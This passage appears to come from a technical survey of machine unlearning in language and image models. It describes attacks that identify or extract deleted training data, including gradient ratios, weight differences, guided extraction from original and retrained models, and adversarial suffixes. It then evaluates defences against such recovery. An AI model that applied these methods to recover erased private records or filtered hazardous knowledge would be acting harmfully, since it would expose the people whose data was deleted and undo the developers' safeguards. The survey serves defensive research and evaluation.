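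Loss is a poor signal of which questions were unlearned, because some questions are hard for other reasons. The gradient measures how steeply the loss changes as the weights change. Unlearning a question raises its loss but not that of neighbouring questions, which probably creates a steep local bump that shows up in the gradient. The researchers found that the loss surface had become more sharply curved around the unlearned questions. Training for longer made these questions easier to identify, so more thorough unlearning may leave a clearer trace of what was deleted.

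The 99% result applies to a narrow case. Although the abstract lists four unlearning methods, the main experiments used only gradient ascent with a retain loss, run for 600 passes over one question. The attack also relies on the adapter being separate from the rest of the model. Gradients from the other weights alone identified the question 32.7% of the time, so a developer who merged the adapter into the model before release would probably make the question harder to identify.

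### Detecting a deleted text

An auditor often has a particular text and wants to know whether the model still shows signs of having trained on it. This task, called membership inference, requires telling deleted texts from texts the model never saw. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (Du, Wang et al., 2024) argues that the usual choice of texts makes unlearning look too successful. The models in the study were small classifiers that guess a writer's age group or income from an online comment. Such a model may classify a comment correctly without having trained on it, so a comment chosen for deletion and an unseen one can look the same even before unlearning.

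They therefore gave the test comments wrong labels, which a model is unlikely to predict confidently unless it was trained on them. For each comment, the auditor trains many models that learn and then unlearn it and many others without it, fits a normal distribution to each group's scores, and checks which distribution better explains the score of the model under test.

With ordinary comments, gradient ascent appeared to lower the detection rate on one model from 21.0% to 1.6%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. With mislabelled comments, the auditor still detected 17.2% after unlearning. Du and colleagues report over 70% in their summary, so detection evidently varies widely between settings. Mislabelled comments are also a deliberate worst case. Retraining without them removed the signal, because a retrained model contains no information about the wrong labels.

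### Comparing the weights before and after

An attacker who kept a copy of the original model can subtract its weights from those of the unlearned model. Deng and colleagues use this difference to work out which concepts a developer erased from an image model. The attacker can already generate those concepts with the original model, but now also learns which ones the developer chose to erase, for example the names of artists who asked for protection.

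The simplified formula edit that turned "church" (vector $c$) into "building" (vector $a$) shows why this works. It changed a matrix $W$ by $\Delta W = W(a-c)\,c^\top/\lVert c\rVert^2$. Multiplying this change by its own transpose gives

$$\Delta W^\top\Delta W = \frac{\lVert W(a-c)\rVert^2}{\lVert c\rVert^4}\;c\,c^\top,$$

which contains only the direction of $c$. For any candidate word with vector $x$, the share of the change that lies along it is

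$$\frac{x^\top\Delta W^\top\Delta W\,x}{\lVert x\rVert^2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Delta W^\top\Delta W)} = \cos^2(x,c).$$

"Church" scores exactly 1 and every word that points elsewhere scores less, so the attacker can read off the answer without generating a picture.

Real edits are messier, so the method of Deng and colleagues combines the changes from many matrices and gives less weight to directions that most words share. It then picks the word that best explains the change, then the word that best explains what is left, and so on. It estimates the number of erased concepts from the point where the best remaining candidate stops standing out.

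In tests with the 1,000 class names of the ImageNet dataset, the method usually recovered the exact set of erased objects. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, it did so every time when UCE had erased 20 objects at once, and 94% of the time when ESD had erased five. Comparing images from the two models worked much less well, finding on average 16% of the five objects erased with ESD, even when given the number of concepts to look for. Because erasing one concept often damages others, this comparison can wrongly identify related objects as erased.

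The attacker's word list must include the erased concept. Deng and colleagues give people's identities as an example of what a developer might want to hide, but they did not test faces because the erasure methods also damaged other content.

Weight differences can reveal text too. *TRACE*, an attack on language models from October 2026, uses changes in the embedding layer to find the tokens involved in unlearning. The attacker then only has to arrange a small set of candidate tokens into sentences. Du and colleagues instead search for an input $\hat x$ and label $\hat y$ whose unlearning gradient points in the same direction as the change in weights $\Delta\theta$, by minimising

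$$\mathcal L_{\text{rec}} = 1 - \cos\big(\nabla_\theta U(\hat x,\hat y),\,\Delta\theta\big).$$

When a model had unlearned one text out of 1,000 by gradient ascent, the attack recovered 81% of that text's words from Pythia-1.4B but only 44% from OPT-1.3B, a model of similar size. The attacker has to know which unlearning method the developer used.

### Extracting text after exact unlearning

A model retrained for exact unlearning holds no residual information about the deleted data. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) show in *Breaking the Gold Standard* that releasing such a model can still help an attacker with access to the original model recover that data.

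They treat the original model's next-token probabilities $p_\theta$ as a blend of the retrained model's, $p_{\theta'}$, and those of an imaginary model $q$ that represents only the deleted data:

$$p_\theta \propto p_{\theta'}^{\,1-\lambda}\,q^{\,\lambda}.$$

Taking logarithms and solving for $q$ gives, up to a constant,

$$\log q = \log p_{\theta'} + w\,(\log p_\theta - \log p_{\theta'}),\qquad w = \frac1\lambda.$$

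This has the same form as classifier-free guidance in image generators. It starts from the retrained model and exaggerates the difference that the deleted data made.

Suppose the original model gives one token a probability of 0.5 and another 0.3, while the retrained model gives them 0.6 and 0.1. The original model alone would output the first token. With $w=2$, the guided score is proportional to $p_\theta^2/p_{\theta'}$, which is 0.42 for the first token and 0.90 for the second. The attack selects the second because training on the deleted text made that token three times as likely.

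Ratios of tiny probabilities can be very large by chance. A token with probability $10^{-7}$ in the original model and $10^{-15}$ in the retrained model would score 10 and beat both. The attack therefore considers only tokens whose probability in the original model is at least $10^{-5}$ times that of the most likely token.

The attacker needs the probabilities from both models and the start of each deleted text. The start is the question for TOFU, and the first half of a sentence for MUSE and for the biology papers, which come from WMDP's general biology collection. The table gives the percentage of continuations that the attack reproduced in full, as measured by ROUGE-L recall.

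| Data and model | Retrained model alone | Original model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE news, Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
| MUSE news, Llama-2-7B | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| TOFU, Llama-2-7B | 1.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| Biology papers, Phi-1.5 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 19.2 |
| Biology papers, Llama-2-7B | 0.6 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

The fair comparison is between the last two columns, because an attacker with the original model could extract some of the text before any unlearning. The retrained model has no memory of the deleted text, but it shows how likely each word would be without that text, which makes it easier to identify what the original model memorized. On simulated patient records, where the attacker might know a name and a date of birth, the rate rose from 14% to 21%, although the retrained model alone reproduced none of the records.

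The gains shrink when the original model has trained on the data for longer, because that model can then reproduce more of the data by itself. The best value of $w$ also differs between models. Wu and colleagues searched for it by comparing the output with the deleted texts, which a real attacker could not do.

Hiding the difference between the two models was hard. Adding unrelated data, ten times as much as had been deleted, lowered the extraction rate only slightly. Adding random noise to the training updates lowered the rate to about that of the original model alone, but the retrained model then performed little better on the retained data than a model that had never trained on that data.

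Scores alone can also reveal that a text was deleted. A deleted text has a low loss in the original model and a higher one in the retrained model, while a text that neither model saw has about the same loss in both. Using this difference, Du and colleagues correctly identified an average of 27.55 texts in a test with 64, while making one mistake. They conclude that retraining is more exposed than approximate unlearning, but this depends on the score used. With a different score, they identified 21.75 texts for NPO and only 4.45 for retraining.

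Comparing two models can also expose people who never asked for deletion. Fu (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, extends membership inference to the retained data. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in a test on an image classifier retrained without the forget set, many retained examples became easier to identify after unlearning.

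### Which leaks would survive perfect removal

Perfect removal could mean that the model no longer contains the answer, or that it matches a model retrained without the data. Targeted Active Search works even if removal is perfect only in the first sense. A model whose weights hold nothing about a patient's treatment can still be trained to refuse questions about it, and an attacker can use those refusals to work out where to look. The refusals count as residual information because a retrained model would not have learned them, but they reveal something about the deletion request rather than the deleted fact.

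Exact unlearning removes such habits along with the answer. Any test $T$ that uses only the unlearned model $\theta_u$ must then give the same result, on average, as on a retrained model $\theta_r$:

$$\Pr[T(\theta_u)=1] = \Pr[T(\theta_r)=1].$$

A refusal can then no longer distinguish a deleted fact from one the model never learned. The equation doesn't cover an attacker who also has the original model $\theta$. For that attacker,

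$$I\big((\theta,\theta_u);D_f\big) \ge I(\theta;D_f),$$

which means that the two models together contain at least as much information about the forget set as the original alone. No change to the second model can reduce that.

| Attack | What the attacker has | Would it work after retraining? |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted Active Search | replies from the unlearned model, retained questions | no |
| Gradient ratio (FUMA) | weights of the unlearned model, candidate questions | no |
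| Audit with mislabelled texts | scores from the unlearned model, the text | no, as tested |
| Weight differences | weights of both models | untested in these studies |
| Score differences | scores from both models, the text | yes, as tested |
| Guided extraction | probabilities from both models, the start of the text | yes, as tested |

Weight differences would probably be much less useful if the developer retrained the model from scratch, because a new training run changes every weight for reasons unrelated to the deletion. The attacker could still compare the two models' outputs. If the original draws churches and the retrained model doesn't, that difference reveals the deleted concept, regardless of how the developer removed it.

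A company that offers its model only through a chat service can withdraw the old version and stop returning probabilities, although users may have saved earlier outputs. A developer who has published the original weights can't take back the copies, and anyone who kept one can compare it with each retrained version.

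## Training models to resist recovery

A developer can run recovery attacks during unlearning and train the model to resist them. This usually lowers the recovery rate, but a lower rate doesn't show whether the model has lost the information or only resists the attacks used in training. An attack that wasn't used in training is a better test, especially if the attacker adapts it to the defended model.

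### Training against shifted activations

Searching for a new suffix at every training step would be very slow. Yuan and colleagues avoid this in their defence, Latent Adversarial Unlearning, by searching for a change in the activations. An adversarial query can only work by changing the activations, so a model that withstands such changes should also withstand many of the queries that cause them. With $h_\theta(x)$ for the activations at a chosen layer, the training problem is

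$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\kappa} -\log \pi_\theta\big(y\mid h_\theta(x)+\delta\big)\Big].$$

The inner step finds the shift $\delta$, of length at most $\kappa$, that makes the forgotten answer most likely. The outer step changes the weights so that the answer stays unlikely even with that shift. This is a min-max problem, in which two optimisations push the same loss in opposite directions.

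A short calculation shows what the outer step learns. Let $g$ be the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to the activations. For small $\kappa$, the best shift is $\kappa g/\lVert g\rVert$, so the outer step lowers approximately

$$\log\pi_\theta\big(y\mid h_\theta(x)\big) + \kappa\lVert g\rVert.$$

Gradient ascent lowers only the first term. The second term makes the answer's probability less sensitive to changes at the chosen layer. Training can lower both terms without removing the information from the weights, so a larger change, a change at another layer, or further training might still recover it.

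Yuan and colleagues shift the activations at layer 4 and optimise the shift for six gradient steps on each batch before updating the weights. Even a random, unoptimised shift helped, so part of the benefit comes from training on varied activations. The table gives ROUGE-L recall on RWKU for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. AdvGA and AdvNPO are the adversarial versions of gradient ascent and NPO. Neighbouring knowledge means related facts that the model should keep, such as who Harry Potter's best friends are after it has forgotten J.K. Rowling.

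| Model | Plain questions | Adversarial prompts | Neighbouring knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.3 | 74.7 | 87.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 64.6 | 68.5 | 79.8 |
| AdvGA | 48.2 | 60.5 | 74.0 |
| NPO | 39.0 | 35.3 | 75.1 |
| AdvNPO | 14.7 | 12.0 | 63.3 |
| NPO with a retain penalty | 40.6 | 43.2 | 77.6 |
| AdvNPO with a retain penalty | 18.9 | 16.0 | 69.4 |

NPO had already lowered the model's score on neighbouring knowledge by 12.5 points, and AdvNPO lowered it by another 11.8. The abstract gives the reduction from the adversarial step as less than 11.6%, but it is 15.7% for AdvNPO here and 41.3% for AdvGA on Llama 3.1. Scores on general tests of reasoning and factual knowledge barely changed, so a developer who ran only those tests would miss the damage.

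The researchers also attacked the defended models with newly optimised suffixes, in one of the few tests where the attack was adapted to the defence. The suffixes still raised recall, by roughly half as much as on models trained with ordinary NPO. The researchers optimised the suffixes on the test questions, so some of the remaining gain may come from answers that the suffixes supplied.

Results on the MUSE news articles are stronger evidence that information remains. MUSE's privacy score should be within five points of zero if nobody can tell that the model was trained on the forgotten articles. The original model scored −99.8, and the six adversarially trained versions scored between −82.2 and −100. The version that scored −82.2 still scored 43.1 on questions about the articles, down from 63.9 before unlearning.

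### Adversarial training for image models

AdvUnlearn brought the min-max idea to image generators in 2024. With $\phi$ for the weights of the text encoder, it combines the ESD loss with a search for the prompt $c^\star$ that best restores the concept:

$$\min_\phi\;\mathcal L_{\mathrm{ESD}}(\phi,c^\star)+\gamma\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{retain}}(\phi).$$

The search uses the loss from UnlearnDiffAtk, and the retain term keeps the model's response to ordinary prompts close to the original. The training changes only the encoder, so AdvUnlearn can block prompts that elicit the forgotten content but can't remove that content from the denoiser.

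Training against many adversarial prompts can also damage concepts that appear alongside the target. In *Unlearn in Context*, Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026) erased five objects at once and measured how often a classifier still recognised the objects the model was supposed to keep. AdvUnlearn scored 45.9%. The researchers attribute such losses to adversarial and augmented prompts that don't specify what to preserve, but plain ESD, which has no adversarial training, scored 47.0%, so adversarial training can explain very little of the loss here.

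Their own method, Diversified Unlearning, starts from the observation that a concept doesn't sit at a single point in the encoder's output. When they added a moderate amount of noise to the vectors for "a photo of Church", the original Stable Diffusion still drew something that a classifier ranked as a church among its top five guesses 91% of the time. Training on the bare name leaves much of that neighbourhood untouched. Diversified Unlearning therefore puts the erased concept $c_e$ and its neutral replacement $c_a$ into the same context $c$:

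$$\min_{\theta'}\;\mathbb E_{c}\,\big\lVert\epsilon_{\theta'}(c+c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta}(c+c_a)\big\rVert_2^2.$$

For the actor Henry Cavill, one prompt might be "Henry Cavill waving" and its target "a man waving". Both include waving, so the loss does not push the model to forget it. Adding this technique to AdvUnlearn raised recognition of the other objects from 45.9% to 73.2%, while the share of successful erasures fell only from 100% to 98.8%.

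The method is less convincing as a defence. When Pham, Truong and colleagues added it to AP, an erasure method that tries to protect other concepts, the Ring-A-Bell attack's success rate on explicit content fell from 46.3% to 39.0%. The method made a larger difference in the test that Lu and colleagues had used, which adds extra noise during sampling. On a 100-point scale, the resemblance of AP's pictures to the erased celebrities fell from 39.6 to 14.9, but the score for another erasure method, AGE, fell only from 33.0 to 29.8.

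Pham, Truong and colleagues suggest that their training destroys concepts instead of steering around them. But none of these attacks adapts to the defended model, because Ring-A-Bell never runs it and the noise test involves no search. A word learned on the defended model would be a much harder test of that claim.

### Training on the answers that leak

The defences above vary the input. RULE, from Reisizadeh and colleagues, varies the output. After a first round of ordinary unlearning, it asks the model each forget-set question many times, scores the replies and adds the leaking ones to the forget set:

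$$\tilde S_f = S_f \cup \{(x,\hat y) : \mathrm{score}(\hat y,y)\ge\tau\}.$$

The model then unlearns this larger forget set, and the cycle repeats. A fixed forget set contains one wording of each answer, but random sampling can produce many others, and RULE trains against the wordings the model actually uses. RULE extends the retain set in a similar way.

On TOFU, a version of RULE that uses GradDiff's loss reduced the expected share of questions with at least one leak in 128 samples to 4.1%, from 83.5% for GradDiff itself. It performed slightly better than the original model on the retained authors (0.397 against 0.369). An appendix table labelled RULE gives 83% for the same leak test, but its figures match GradDiff's at every number of samples, so it is probably mislabelled.

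The 4.1% is far below the 62.2% that the retrained model reached by guessing. This could mean that RULE's model no longer gives usable answers about these authors. But if it gives plausible answers and avoids only the correct ones, its weights must still depend on which answers are correct, and that counts as retained information under Deeb and Roger's definition. A developer who wants the model to match one retrained without the data should therefore treat a rate far below the retrained model's as a problem too.

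RULE worked less well on the MUSE news articles, where the developer first has to turn running text into questions. The average best score among 128 samples was 0.68, compared with 0.94 for NPO and 0.79 for BLUR-NPO. The score on retained articles fell from 0.32 for the original model to 0.20, compared with 0.30 for NPO. The reported tests use repeated sampling, the same attack RULE trains against, so they don't show how well it resists a reworded question or an optimised suffix.

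### Three defences tested with fixed prompts

*Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) introduces ERUF, a method meant to weaken a model's internal representation of a person. ERUF compares activations on prompts about that person with activations on other prompts to find a direction that separates the two. Temporary modules shrink the part of each activation along that direction whenever it is unusually large. A low-rank adapter then learns to reproduce the resulting behaviour without the modules.

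On Llama-3.1-8B, the recovery rate over nine families of prompts fell from 63.9% to 20.2%. The prompts included aliases, descriptions that omit the name, and multi-turn conversations. Recovery remained highest for prompts that pressed the model to answer (34.1%) and for prompts in other languages (32.8%). The researchers do not describe using the defended model's replies to search for better prompts.

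Mahmood and colleagues also measured how much probability the model gave to words associated with the person during the first ten steps of a reply. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model never named the forgotten people, yet gave these words three times as much probability as before unlearning. Qwen 8B gave them eleven times as much. Low values on other models are weaker evidence of forgetting than they look, because one of ERUF's losses directly penalises the tokens of the person's name. Mahmood and colleagues don't claim deletion, and one reason not to is that anyone who receives the adapter as a separate file can run the original model without it.

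Yu, Duan and colleagues (2026) combine three forget losses in *Cascade*. One weakens the parts of the network that respond more strongly to the forget set than to the retain set, another compresses the forget set's representations to make them harder to tell apart, and the third lowers the probability of the forgotten answers. They tested each model with 11 fixed prompts for each of 400 TOFU questions. Averaged over five kinds of prompt, 0.10% of Cascade's replies contained the answer. NPO scored zero, but its replies shared much more wording with the answers (0.268 against 0.043 for Cascade), so exact matching evidently misses partial leaks.

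Extraction strength, another of their measures, suggests suppression. It is roughly the share of an answer that the model can complete when given the rest. On Qwen3-4B, it was 0.83 for the original model, 0.47 for Cascade and 0.09 for a retrained model. Cascade's replies to the questions shared almost no wording with the answers, but when given about half of an answer, the model could often finish it. Cascade still ranks first on this model because the summary score excludes extraction strength.

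Layer-selective unlearning, from Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, confines the training to layers that affect the forget set strongly and the retain set weakly. It ranks each layer $\ell$ by the ratio of two gradients,

$$\mathrm{Sig}(\ell)=\frac{\lVert\nabla_{\theta^{(\ell)}}\mathcal L_{\mathrm{forget}}\rVert_2}{\lVert\nabla_{\theta^{(\ell)}}\mathcal L_{\mathrm{retain}}\rVert_2+\varepsilon},$$

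trains the highest-ranked layers, and adds more if the model still reproduces the forget set. The other layers keep their weights, along with any facts stored there. Deeb and Roger's experiment with frozen layers shows how completely such facts can survive.

Jailbreak prompts recovered forgotten content 11.6% of the time with the layer-selective method, compared with 16.5% with SURE+NPO, an earlier method designed to survive rounding. The main results report no search tuned to the defended model. Ranjan and colleagues also expected larger changes in fewer layers to survive rounding better, but their figures don't support this. Rounding a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to four bits raised its memorisation score from 12.4 to 24.4 out of 100 with the layer-selective method and from 16.0 to 24.2 with SURE+NPO, so the layer-selective method no longer had the lower score.

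### Keeping the information out of the weights

One way to prevent recovery is to keep the content out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data from which they had filtered text about biological threats. They flagged documents with a list of terms, then checked those documents with a classifier. The resulting models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. Training on ten harmless passages, by contrast, undid most of RMU's effect. Filtered models could still use the missing information when someone put it in the prompt, as *UnUnlearning* predicts for any model.

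Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't be used to meet a deletion request that arrives afterwards. It can also miss content. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers filtered explicit images out of its training data, still produced more than half as many flagged pictures as version 1.4.

A capable model may also work out some of what the filter removed. Finding a flaw in a program, for example, takes much the same skill as writing and debugging one, so a filter cannot remove that skill without making the model worse at programming.

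In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) propose a different approach for existing models. They first trained a model to imitate the outputs of a teacher trained without the unwanted data. Even with this ideal teacher, a little further training restored the model's old abilities. Matching the behaviour of such a teacher is therefore not enough to remove information from the weights.

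Starting the imitation from random weights gave a different result. When a randomly initialised student learned from an unlearned model's outputs, it acquired the behaviour but not the hidden abilities. Information theory explains why. If $O$ stands for the teacher's outputs during distillation and $Y$ for a forgotten answer, the student's weights $\theta_s$ can learn about $Y$ only through $O$, so

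$$I(\theta_s;Y)\le I(O;Y).$$

The student can't learn information that is stored in the teacher but never reflected in those outputs. However, if the teacher's probabilities still favour the forgotten answer, the student can learn that preference.

Training a student from random weights takes a lot of computing, so their method, UNDO, adds noise to a copy of the unlearned model's weights and distils the unlearned model into that copy. More noise erases more of the hidden knowledge, but repairing the model then takes more computing. The bound above no longer applies, because some of the old weights remain. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the computing. The tests used synthetic language and arithmetic tasks, for which the researchers could filter the data perfectly and train that comparison model.

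### What each defence costs and how well it has stood up

For each approach, the table lists the hardest test described above and whether the attack adapted to the defended model. Further training counts as an adapted attack because it works on the defended model's own weights.

| Approach | Main cost | Reported damage | Hardest test | Adapted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvNPO | six extra gradient steps per batch | neighbouring knowledge 75.1 → 63.3, compared with NPO | new suffixes | yes |
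| AdvUnlearn | a prompt search during training | similar to ESD with five objects | RECORD, learned vectors | yes |
| Diversified Unlearning | about 20 prompt sets per concept | usually less than the method it extends | Ring-A-Bell, extra noise | no |
| RULE | repeated sampling between training rounds | none on TOFU; retained news 0.32 → 0.20 | 128 samples | no |
| ERUF | one adapter | up to 4.5 points on standard tests; some related musicians suppressed | nine prompt families | no |
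| Cascade | three extra losses | TOFU utility 0.67 → 0.61 on Llama | 11 prompts per question | no |
| Layer-selective unlearning | about 20 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model | little before rounding | jailbreaks, four-bit rounding | no |
| Filtering before training | a complete training run | none observed on unrelated abilities | 10,000 steps of further training | yes |
| Distillation with noise | 60–80% of retraining | depends on the noise and how well distillation repairs it | further training | yes |

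Researchers have mostly tested the methods that need little compute against fixed prompts, while they have tested filtering and distillation against attackers who could change the weights. A company that serves its model only through a chat window may reasonably choose a method that needs less compute, since its users can't retrain the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can try the attacks that change them.
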